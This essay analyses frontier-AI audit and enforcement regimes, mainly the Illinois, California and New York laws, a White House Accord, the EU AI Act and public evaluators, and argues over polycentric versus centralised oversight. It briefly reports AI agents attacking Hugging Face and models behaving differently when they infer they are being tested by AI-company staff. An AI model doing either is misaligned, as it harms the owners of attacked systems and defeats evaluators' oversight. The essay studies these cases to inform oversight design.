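Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, unredacted, but the company may make them read on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The act mentions documents and other materials but gives no explicit right to interview staff, which could matter a great deal. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, says that access to a million documents is as useless as none, and that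 auditors "need access to people, primarily".

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company makes the redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets and cybersecurity, and must explain them as far as those reasons allow. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, and if they ask for access to the report, it again comes with redactions. The enforcer therefore ordinarily sees about as much of the audit as the public does. Another clause exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

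Only the Attorney General can sue for violations of these duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It applies to failing to have an audit, making misleading statements about risk and breaking the company's own framework. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act sets no penalty for careless auditors and no deadline for their reports, so the public may see nothing until well into 2028 or later.

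### California, New York and Virginia

Illinois built on California's earlier law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own precautions while government bodies verify what they claim. They do this mainly through incident reports, summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and protection for whistleblowers. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same model, with penalties like those in Illinois and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither law has an equivalent of the Illinois audit.

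In September 2026 California added two laws about AI auditors. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs) and that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. An IVO is a private body that the state designates for its demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

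The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them by 1 January 2028. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market rates. But no company has to hire one, and the state explicitly declines to endorse any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed the agency's standards would be relevant but not conclusive evidence.

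The bill started out much stronger. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the earlier versions, in which private bodies would have certified AI models, withdrawn certificates from models that fell short, and reported to the Attorney General. Courts would have presumed that a developer with a certificate had taken reasonable care. Later versions put a new state commission in charge. The final law contains neither the commission nor the presumption. Companies lost the main legal advantage of hiring an IVO, but the public also avoided a system in which a lenient certifier could have helped a careless company in court.

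AB 1405 is stricter about who may call themselves an auditor. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 auditors must register to sell "covered" AI audits in California, and anyone can report an auditor for misconduct. SB 813 defines covered audits as those that assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while they are taking part in its audit, whereas an earlier draft barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards.

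Illinois will thus require audits but will not license the auditors. California will register auditors, but frontier developers will not have to use them. The two schemes would complement each other, but the Illinois act does not refer to California's register. An auditor struck off in California could still offer to do the Illinois audit, and the company would only have to argue that the auditor had "demonstrated competence".

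Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", yet Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. California's criteria for IVOs might help fill the gap, but they are due only on the day the Illinois duty begins, and the register follows a year later.

Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of how the state might license IVOs. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* predicts that legislators will consider a bill in early 2027.

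### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

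The Accord gives the external auditor a broader task than the Illinois act does. The controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release, and should keep models from hacking into systems. An auditor who tests these controls could find that a company's whole plan is inadequate. But the findings go to the board, the company has no duty to publish them, and no official can punish it for ignoring them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

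Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has set itself a deadline of 31 December 2026 to form its internal safety team and hire an external auditor. No deadline applies to the audits themselves. By the end of January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for technical controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting.

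The Accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the worst risks. Customers might then mistake a limited report for approval of the whole system. The criticism is sound, although Desai runs an audit firm that sells accredited assurance and would profit from stricter rules about who can do this work. The Accord lacks even the protections in the Illinois act, which leaves "financial interest" undefined but bans fees that depend on the result and makes auditors disclose their conflicts.

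Illinois law may offer an indirect way to punish the worst behaviour. It forbids large developers to make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General might have a case against a signatory that claimed a clean audit after its auditor had found serious faults, though a signatory that said nothing about the audit would face less legal risk.

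### Federal testing and the threat to state law

The federal government also tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that works with developers by agreement. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI under which companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Goryachev (2026) notes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that the framework includes a classified threshold. Security concerns may justify the secrecy, but the public can hardly see how the threshold is applied without knowing what it is.

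Compulsory testing would not necessarily give the evaluator much power. Under one proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations, the agency could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology says the agency's staff and tools would limit the value of such a requirement. It adds that with roughly five frontier companies to assess, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

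The federal government may override the states' AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The White House has also proposed a national framework that would override them without creating a new regulator, according to the summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. If Congress enacted it in that form, the only American legal requirement to audit frontier models could disappear before anyone had carried out an audit.

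Illinois's act lets a company comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if the state has designated that standard and it requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. A company that chose this route and then broke the federal standard would also violate Illinois law. The Accord seems unlikely to qualify, since it is voluntary and doesn't define independence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has also called for national rules, so the states and Washington disagree less about whether there should be a national law than about what it should contain.

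### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority far more power. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the Illinois maximum for a repeated violation.

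These powers do not amount to a regular outside audit. Developers mostly assess their own models, many of them under a voluntary code of practice that helps them show compliance. The code asks for external evaluators in some cases, but the developer usually selects them. In routine practice, the European system for general-purpose models therefore resembles the American one, except that in Europe a public body can check for itself when it doubts what a company has reported.

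The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. These are much closer to the systems that ordinary people encounter, but here too most developers may assess themselves. Where the law requires an outside assessor, as it does for some biometric systems, the developer chooses and pays one that a national authority has approved, called a *notified body*. National authorities can fine developers that break the rules. The Commission's November 2025 amendment package, the "digital omnibus", postpones the high-risk duties to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

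Each notified body must tell the others about approvals it has refused, suspended or withdrawn, and an applicant must declare that it has not applied to another body at the same time. Both rules discourage *auditor shopping*, in which a company picks, or threatens to switch to, the auditor most likely to give a favourable report. Nothing in the Accord or the Illinois act discourages this practice.

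### Public institutes and private evaluators

Organisations with no power to punish anyone do some of the most technically demanding work. The UK government founded the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 to study and test advanced models. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need to please a client, but it has no legal right to enter a company or demand access to a model. If a developer refused access, the institute could do little more than complain publicly.

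METR, a Californian non-profit, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It also investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its developers or users. Such evaluators negotiate access with each company, and the terms often limit what they may publish.

Krywko describes a plan, published by Amodei on 12 September, to give outside evaluators much more access by placing them inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo worries that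 evaluators with a desk and a badge would become friends with the people they had to criticise.

The critics have a point, but their two main demands conflict. Chiodo wants auditors to rely more on talking to staff than on reading documents, but auditors who spend months talking to staff are likely to get to know them, which could make the auditors less independent. Rotating the evaluators or having someone else choose them might help. Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial rather than technical. An outside referee who could see the unredacted text would be sensible, but neither Amodei's plan nor the Illinois act provides for one.

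Evaluators also face a problem that financial auditors do not, because a model may behave differently in a test than it does with the public. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found in August 2026 that models behaved differently depending on who they inferred the user was, and tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. The effects were small on average. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also describes the assessment of AI systems as an open technical problem.

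### The powers compared

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker can see | What the public sees | Who can punish, and how much | When it begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company | Unredacted materials, under the company's security rules | Summary and redacted report | Attorney General: up to $1m, then up to $3m per violation | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
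| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an IVO; the state designates IVOs | The company may pay | Whatever the parties agree | The state's criteria; no duty to publish audits | The state can suspend or end a designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No rule on selection, but auditors must register | No set payer; auditors pay registration fees | Whatever the parties agree | Register of auditors | The state can remove auditors and refer cases to the Attorney General | 1 January 2029 |
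| California SB 53 | No outside audit required | – | The state receives incident reports and risk summaries | Company's framework and model reports | Attorney General: up to $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside audit required | – | The state receives incident reports | Company's framework and model reports | Attorney General: up to $1m, then up to $3m | 1 January 2027 |
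| Virginia HB 797 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Bill possible in early 2027 |
| White House Accord | The company | The company | No set terms | No duty to publish | Nobody | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |
| US federal testing | The government, if the company agrees | Taxpayers | Models up to 30 days before release | Little, because of confidentiality terms | Nobody | Voluntary framework reviewed August 2026 |
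| EU, general-purpose models | The Commission when it investigates; otherwise mostly the company | The Commission or the company | Documents and, if the Commission demands it, the model | Summary of training data; little about assessments | Commission: up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Fines from August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | The company, where the law requires a notified body | The company | Technical documents and, if necessary, data and the model | Entry in an EU database for many systems | National authorities: up to 3% of turnover or €15m for most breaches | December 2027 and August 2028 under the digital omnibus |
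| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, if the company agrees | Taxpayers | Whatever the parties agree | Reports that the institute decides to publish | Nobody | Since 2023 |
| METR, Apollo Research | The evaluator and the company, by agreement | Varies | Whatever the parties agree | Varies | Nobody | No legal duty |

The bodies that examine AI models most closely cannot penalize companies, and the American officials who can mostly see what companies choose to disclose. Only the European Commission can both examine a model and impose a large fine. Whenever American law or the Accord calls for an outside auditor, the company being audited chooses the auditor.

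### Where bodies check the same thing

The clearest overlap is in testing for dangerous abilities. CAISI, the British institute and private evaluators may all test the same model for hacking skill or knowledge of biological weapons. In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1. The Ostroms count joint projects among the ways independent bodies form a system.

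The powers of the state attorneys general also overlap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the Illinois act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, so a company will probably publish much the same framework in all three states. If it broke that framework in 2028, all three attorneys general could sue over the same conduct, and any one of them could act even if the others were busy, timid or friendly with the company. The states are much more likely to punish too little than too much, because three first-violation penalties of $1 million are unlikely to overwhelm an AI company. In Ostrom's laboratory games, by contrast, players harmed themselves when they could fine one another but not talk.

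The Accord's auditor and the Illinois auditor will also overlap from 2028, because both will examine a company's internal controls. But a company could hire the same firm for both jobs and have a single inspection satisfy both arrangements. If the firm missed a fault for one purpose, it would probably miss it for the other. To avoid duplication, California's SB 813 requires the state to accept, where practicable, reports that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. This saves money but reduces the duplication that people who favour overlapping auditors want.

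The other arrangements operate separately. A notified body that approves a biometric system in Germany and an auditor who checks an Illinois developer's plan for catastrophic risks look for different faults in different products. New York City's law on hiring tools, which requires employers to arrange bias audits, has no connection with New York State's RAISE Act. Together these bodies check a wider range of products and faults than any one of them could, but none would catch another's mistakes. The new American audit duties and promises concern frontier models and their gravest risks, so they provide no outside check on the ordinary systems used to decide about jobs, loans and benefits, apart from local exceptions like New York City's.

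### Whether this is a polycentric system

Under the Ostroms' definition of polycentric governance, whether bodies take one another into account matters more than how many there are. The states do this when they write rules. They copy each other's definitions, which gives auditors and the public some shared vocabulary, and Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. People also move between the bodies. Since working on Ziosi's report, one contributor has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves could spread knowledge and help the bodies cooperate, but they also make capture easier.

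The connections between jurisdictions are weaker once the rules are in place. Illinois officials may pass reports of serious incidents to the federal government and to appropriate state agencies, but they don't have to, and the act includes no channel for sharing them with New York or California. Illinois would recognise an equivalent federal audit but has no matching provision for audits under another state's law. Publication partly makes up for this because any regulator in the world can download the reports, though without the parts the company has redacted.

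California has one real procedure for coordination. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements if they meet certain conditions. If the state agency concludes that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate and report back. This is a small example of what the Ostroms meant by polycentric governance, since each body keeps its own authority but has to respond to the other. The legislature could extend the procedure to auditors whom another state has disciplined.

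No institution is responsible for resolving disagreements between auditors. Suppose that in 2028 one firm reports under the Accord that a company's controls work, and another reports in Illinois that the company has departed from its own plan. The Attorney General could sue the company, and a court would decide whether it had broken the act. But no one would be responsible for explaining to the public why the auditors differed or telling other companies which method to follow. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may reduce such conflicts, but this lets the companies being audited decide what counts as a good audit.

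The European Union comes closer to a polycentric system. National authorities and notified bodies make their own decisions, must inform one another, and can turn to the Commission when national authorities disagree about whether a product should stay on the market. The system also has a strong central authority, which the Ostroms' definition allows. The digital omnibus would strengthen that authority by moving supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office.

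The American arrangements do not yet count as polycentric governance. They include several independent bodies, with some overlap, but these bodies have few ways to use, question or correct one another's findings. The arrangements also do not meet Ostrom's seventh principle, that higher levels of government should recognise the right of lower ones to make their own rules. The federal government is trying to override the states, and Illinois has barred its cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

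## The case for many overlapping auditors

People who favour polycentric governance would close the gaps between American AI auditors and enforcers by connecting the existing bodies and having them check one another's work, rather than by putting one body in charge. In *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, McGinnis (2016) defines a polycentric system as having overlapping jurisdictions as well as the mutual adjustment that the Ostroms described. McGinnis treats the full definition as an ideal that no real system reaches, but thinks that even an imperfect version gives people several ways to get a problem fixed. For example, a job applicant rejected by biased software could go to a state attorney general, a federal agency or a journalist, and would need only one of them to take an interest.

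Applied to AI, the case consists of four arguments. They have different premises, so one can fail without the others.

### Several bodies are harder to capture

A company with a single regulator has only that regulator to win over. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that dividing the job among several regulators can help even if none of them is public-spirited. In their economic model, a company knows things about itself that the government does not, and each regulator can discover only some of them. The government keeps regulators honest by rewarding them for what they report. The reward has to match the bribe they could get for keeping quiet, so anything that reduces the bribe also reduces what the government has to pay.

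To see how separation does this, suppose an AI company has two hidden faults, A and B. Concealing A is worth $10 million to the company if B also stays hidden, but only $4 million if B is exposed, because the authorities will then restrict the product anyway. A single auditor who has found A, and knows that nobody has found B, can ask for $10 million to stay silent.

Now suppose that one auditor looks for A and another looks for B, and that they don't share their findings. The auditor who finds A no longer knows how much the company would pay for silence. The company would refuse to pay $10 million if the other auditor had already reported B, and a refused request for a bribe is dangerous evidence against the auditor who made it. To be sure that the company will accept, the auditor can ask for only $4 million. The government can therefore keep this auditor honest for a little over $4 million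 instead of $10 million.

Laffont and Martimort's result holds only if regulators make safe offers of this kind and each regulator knows something different. The second condition is a problem for people who want overlap, because it means the model supports dividing the work between auditors, not having two of them look for the same fault.

*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) studies an arrangement closer to overlap. In its model, a company's care is investigated once before any accident and again afterwards, and using a different monitor each time makes capture harder. Large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide, so a company that deals with the same monitor throughout can save money by spreading the bribes over more occasions. If a second monitor investigates the accident, the first can safely take a bribe only where the second would not discover it.

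Canada's Department of Transport once set aviation safety standards, licensed airlines, ran airports and investigated accidents. Worries about independence later led the government to give the investigations to a separate board. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face is an early example in AI of investigation after the event. But METR also tests OpenAI's models by agreement, so the roles of tester and investigator were not fully separate.

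American antitrust law duplicates enforcement more directly. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission, with powers very close to those the Justice Department already had. The official reason was that the department had too much work. Aubert and Laffont doubt this in *Multiregulation in developing countries* (2000), because a new bureau inside the department would have solved that problem. They think Congress may have wanted the two enforcers to compete, so that neither had too much discretion.

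The same economists warn that some benefits of having several regulators disappear if the regulators collude with one another. Hiriart and colleagues also cite a model by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny in which several officials each demand their own bribe, and total bribery becomes excessive.

Ties to industry are probably a greater danger for AI auditors than bribery. Estache and Martimort, in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, observe that expert regulators often come from the industry they oversee and later return to it. They doubt that electing regulators would make them much more independent, since they would then represent other interests. If so, it may be sensible to mix auditors with different loyalties. A civil servant, an evaluator funded by charitable grants and a commercial auditor may all be biased, but a company would have to win each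 of them over in a different way.

### Several bodies can try different methods

No standard for auditing frontier models exists yet. If a single agency chose one method now and that method missed a kind of problem, every audit would miss it, and nobody would have results from other methods to compare.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) imagine seven private regulators that check whether facial recognition treats different groups of people alike. Three check whether the training data represents all the groups. Three run statistical tests on systems in use. The seventh asks jury-like panels to judge test cases. Each government decides which regulators it trusts. In the example, Canada accepts all seven, Japan rejects the one that uses panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the three that inspect training data.

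Most companies in this example hire only one regulator, so there is plenty of variety but little overlap. The exception is a company that uses the jury method but also wants to sell in Japan, because it has to hire a second regulator that runs statistical tests. Hadfield and Clark suggest that Japan could also use data from the jury audits to find out whether that method meets its goals after all.

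While auditing methods are immature, the best reason for overlap seems to be that it helps reveal mistakes in those methods. If two methods give different verdicts on the same system, at least one is probably wrong, and someone can look for the mistake. If every system gets only one audit, different verdicts may just mean that the systems are different.

The argument assumes that auditors publish their methods and that people can eventually tell which methods worked. That is reasonable for faults that show up quickly and often, such as misidentifying people with dark skin, but less so for catastrophes. A test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon could be useless for years before anyone noticed. Governments could partly address this problem by giving auditors models with planted faults and counting how many they found.

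Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about international cooperation in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They think it can keep up with AI only if it is networked and distributed.

The economist Christos Makridis's 2025 argument for polycentric governance begins with property rights. AI companies and the owners of text and images disagree about what counts as fair use and who should be paid. Makridis expects any legal settlement to be temporary unless it deals with the lack of property rights online. He proposes combining polycentric governance with licences on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain jointly. A ledger can show whether a company has a licence for a picture, but not whether its model is safe. Still, independent bodies can use a shared record to coordinate without a common superior. AI auditors could do this with a public register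 of the faults each had found, which would not need a blockchain.

### Private bodies can build expertise faster

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, see two problems with existing regulation. Governments cannot turn laws into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. If they leave the requirements to industry, companies end up making choices about values that elected governments should make. Hadfield and Clark's solution is a regulatory market, which works as follows:

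1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or charities, develop ways to achieve it and apply for a licence.
3. Every company in the field must hire a licensed regulator, which can impose requirements and collect fines.
4. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

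To address the risk of biological weapons, the government might appoint a group of experts to license companies that test frontier models. A testing company would get a licence only if its work justified high confidence that a model would not make it easier for terrorists to produce such weapons. The experts would define "high confidence" and revise the definition as testing methods improved.

Companies could choose and switch regulators. Hadfield and Clark expect the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency, because every licensed regulator has to achieve the outcome the government sets. This depends largely on whether the government can measure that outcome. Counting works for car accidents, but the government has no comparable measure for catastrophes that have not happened.

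One argument for private regulators is that governments struggle to pay enough to hire top engineers. Hadfield and Clark also think that public employees lack the incentives and support to invent new regulatory technology. Private investors can back several approaches at once and accept that some will fail, and engineers who leave AI companies can bring what they know to a testing firm. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025) also favours private governance, along with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision and relaxed rules. However, the UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that does some of the most demanding testing anywhere. This suggests that a well-funded public body can attract experts, though not that most governments will create one.

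Frontier AI may also be a poor place to start a regulatory market. The scheme has the advantage that a government could supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but only six companies signed the White House Accord, so a government might end up with more regulators than companies. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were developing a type of AI. Their scheme looks better suited to hiring software or credit scoring, where there are many companies and the government can measure more of the harm.

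Auditors may also lack independence from the AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some of the necessary experts would probably come from AI companies and might have a financial stake in them. It suggests making them sell their shares, keeping people with recent industry experience off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff from the industry. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, raises the possibility that AI companies would buy the start-ups meant to regulate them. California's SB 813 provides for state-approved private bodies but does not require anyone to hire them, so demand for their services may be small.

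### A watcher who is watched is more credible

Advocates of overlap can build on Knowles and Richards's point about checks on power by arguing that a second audit also gives the public evidence about the first. People who cannot assess an audit can still understand that a second auditor saw the same material, stood to gain from finding a mistake in the first audit, and didn't find one. Jurors reason similarly when a defence lawyer has no questions for a prosecution witness.

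This also eases the problem of who guards the guardians. If auditors and enforcers watch one another, nobody has to take a final guardian on faith. O'Neill's point that every guarantee has gaps would still apply, since all the guardians could miss the same thing.

The case for overlapping auditors depends on the second auditor having both the access and the motive to contradict the first. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to expose competitors who cheat. But auditors who depend on the same few clients may not want a reputation for causing trouble, and in Illinois, auditors will see only redacted versions of each other's audits. The argument is stronger for bodies with different sources of money, such as a publicly funded institute and a consumer group, if the law gives both enough access.

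### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In one aviation case, other countries' regulators acted while the leading one hesitated. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and authorities elsewhere relied heavily on its work. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. In both accidents, software that Boeing had added to the MAX pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

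The authorities then responded within days of one another:

- **11 March:** China and Indonesia grounded the MAX. The FAA said it was still airworthy.
- **12 March:** Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed. The FAA said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft.
- **13 March:** Canada closed its airspace to the MAX, and the FAA grounded it later that day.

After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. Hadfield and Clark treat the case as a warning about neglected oversight, because government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes that the FAA's supervision was inadequate.

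Foreign authorities became more demanding afterwards. Experts from nine of them joined a review of how the FAA had certified the MAX, and the European agency separately assessed the redesigned aircraft. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, and the European agency followed on 27 January 2021 with some conditions of its own. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023.

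Each of these authorities controlled its own airspace, so each could ground the MAX without first persuading the FAA, which is an advantage of having several centres of authority. What the early groundings achieved is less clear. No MAX crashed in the two days between the Chinese decision and the American one, and the FAA attributed its change of mind to new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. Being almost alone must have put pressure on the agency, but nobody can say how much that affected its decision.

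Overlap had also failed before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because the many authorities that approved the aircraft had largely accepted one authority's inspection. AI regulators could make the same mistake if they save money by accepting one another's audits. The MAX is good evidence that independent bodies can stop relying on a regulator that is too slow, but it does little to show that they find faults in time, since 346 people had died before any of them grounded the aircraft.

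### The two inspectors of American nuclear power

Two permanent organizations inspect American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a public body, enforces the law and can fine a company or shut down a reactor. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the utilities' own inspectorate, has no legal powers but tries to raise plants above the legal minimum. About every two years, its inspectors and experienced staff from other companies visit each plant, and INPO then grades it.

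Companies have two strong reasons to care about their INPO grades. Their chief executives learn one another's results at a private annual meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poorly run plant costs its owner more to insure. An AI insurer could use several auditors' reports in the same way, if it had enough experience of AI accidents to know which findings predict them.

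Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a severe report on its management, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. Each body probably achieved more than it would have alone, because the NRC could shut the plant down and INPO could tell the owner, with the authority of other operators, that the problems went well beyond a few employees sleeping on duty.

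INPO's confidentiality seems to rule it out as a model for visible functioning. Its defenders can answer that the system as a whole has to function visibly, but not every part of it. The NRC publishes its own inspection reports and a performance rating for each reactor. NRC staff can also read INPO's evaluations, but almost no one else can, because secrecy helps operators to be candid. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO safety reports from a consumer group, the Critical Mass Energy Project.

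The defence is convincing for nuclear power because a strong public regulator, the NRC, works alongside the private one, INPO. It does not yet apply to AI in the United States. The White House Accord has an equivalent of INPO's confidential reports, but no American body has powers over AI like the NRC's over nuclear power.

Even two established inspectors can miss the same fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid. Both the NRC and INPO had been inspecting the plant for years.

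### What the advocates have to show

Overlapping auditors can deliver what their advocates promise only if they are independent in practice. Auditors with separate names and offices may still share clients, test methods and former colleagues. It would be a sign of independence if auditors sometimes contradicted one another in public, or if one kept reporting serious faults after losing a client for doing so.

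Multiple auditors also have to find more faults than a single auditor would. If two auditors each miss a certain fault one time in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in 25. But the pair should be compared with a single auditor that has their combined budget and could use it to search more thoroughly.

Oversight can build public trust only if people notice it. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, passengers found out within hours because airlines cancelled their flights. But hardly anyone will come across a redacted audit on an AI company's website, however many auditors have signed it.

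## The case for one public authority

The simplest reason to prefer a single public authority to a group of overlapping auditors is that people might learn to recognise one inspector of AI but are unlikely to keep track of a dozen. The authority could examine AI systems itself and punish companies that break the rules. Alternatively, private auditors could continue examining AI systems while one public body oversaw the auditors, as the United States arranged for financial audits after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001.

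### One agency that inspects and punishes

A single public authority would combine the testing skills of today's institutes and evaluators with the state's power to demand access and impose penalties. The people who found a fault would work alongside the people who could order a company to fix it.

A legislature could give the same legal powers to three agencies, so those powers don't by themselves justify having only one. But a single agency gives one verdict, which avoids conflicting certificates. If it misses a serious fault, voters know whom to blame and legislators know what to reform. David Lowery thought both were harder to know where many local governments share the work. Several bodies running the same test on a frontier model would also have to hire from the same small group of specialists.

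### Who inspects other dangerous industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at who does the auditing in nine industries or fields, mostly in the United States. They included aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, the annual reports of listed companies, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. For each one, the researchers recorded how far a public body developed the audit methods, collected the evidence, judged it and checked the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more of this work under four conditions:

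- The risks are uncertain.
- An accident could do serious harm to people outside the industry.
- Checking a company's claims is expensive and intrusive.
- The auditor has to see sensitive information.

Market concentration also favored public oversight, since an agency can inspect a handful of companies itself but not thousands. Nuclear cybersecurity and aircraft safety met most of these conditions, and public bodies were heavily involved in both. Radio devices are too numerous and varied for an agency to test every one, so private bodies do most of the testing.

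Stein and colleagues would let companies choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. Neither is true of frontier AI, yet both the Illinois act and the White House Accord let companies choose their auditors.

However, the study proposes dividing the work between public inspectors and private auditors. Public inspectors would take part directly in tests that concern critical risks and need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors, overseen by a public body, could examine a company's management and most of its security, and run standard tests on its models from the outside.

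Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for this. They scaled the staff of comparable agencies to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and the industry has grown a great deal since. They also assume that a difficult audit could need up to a dozen people for a single threat. On that assumption, five bodies that each tested a model for the same threat could need up to 60. They call their estimates rough, but anyone who takes them seriously has a reason to pool the experts.

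The study is better evidence of what governments do than of what works. It did not measure whether any of the nine arrangements found more faults than another would have. It assumes, based on economic theory, that oversight works well when the type of auditor suits the type of risk, but some industries may have public inspectors for historical or political reasons. The study found heavy public involvement in aviation, among other fields, yet the American regulator still certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

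### What happened to international bodies

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of treaties and international organisations. Its best example of central power is the World Trade Organization, whose rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them.

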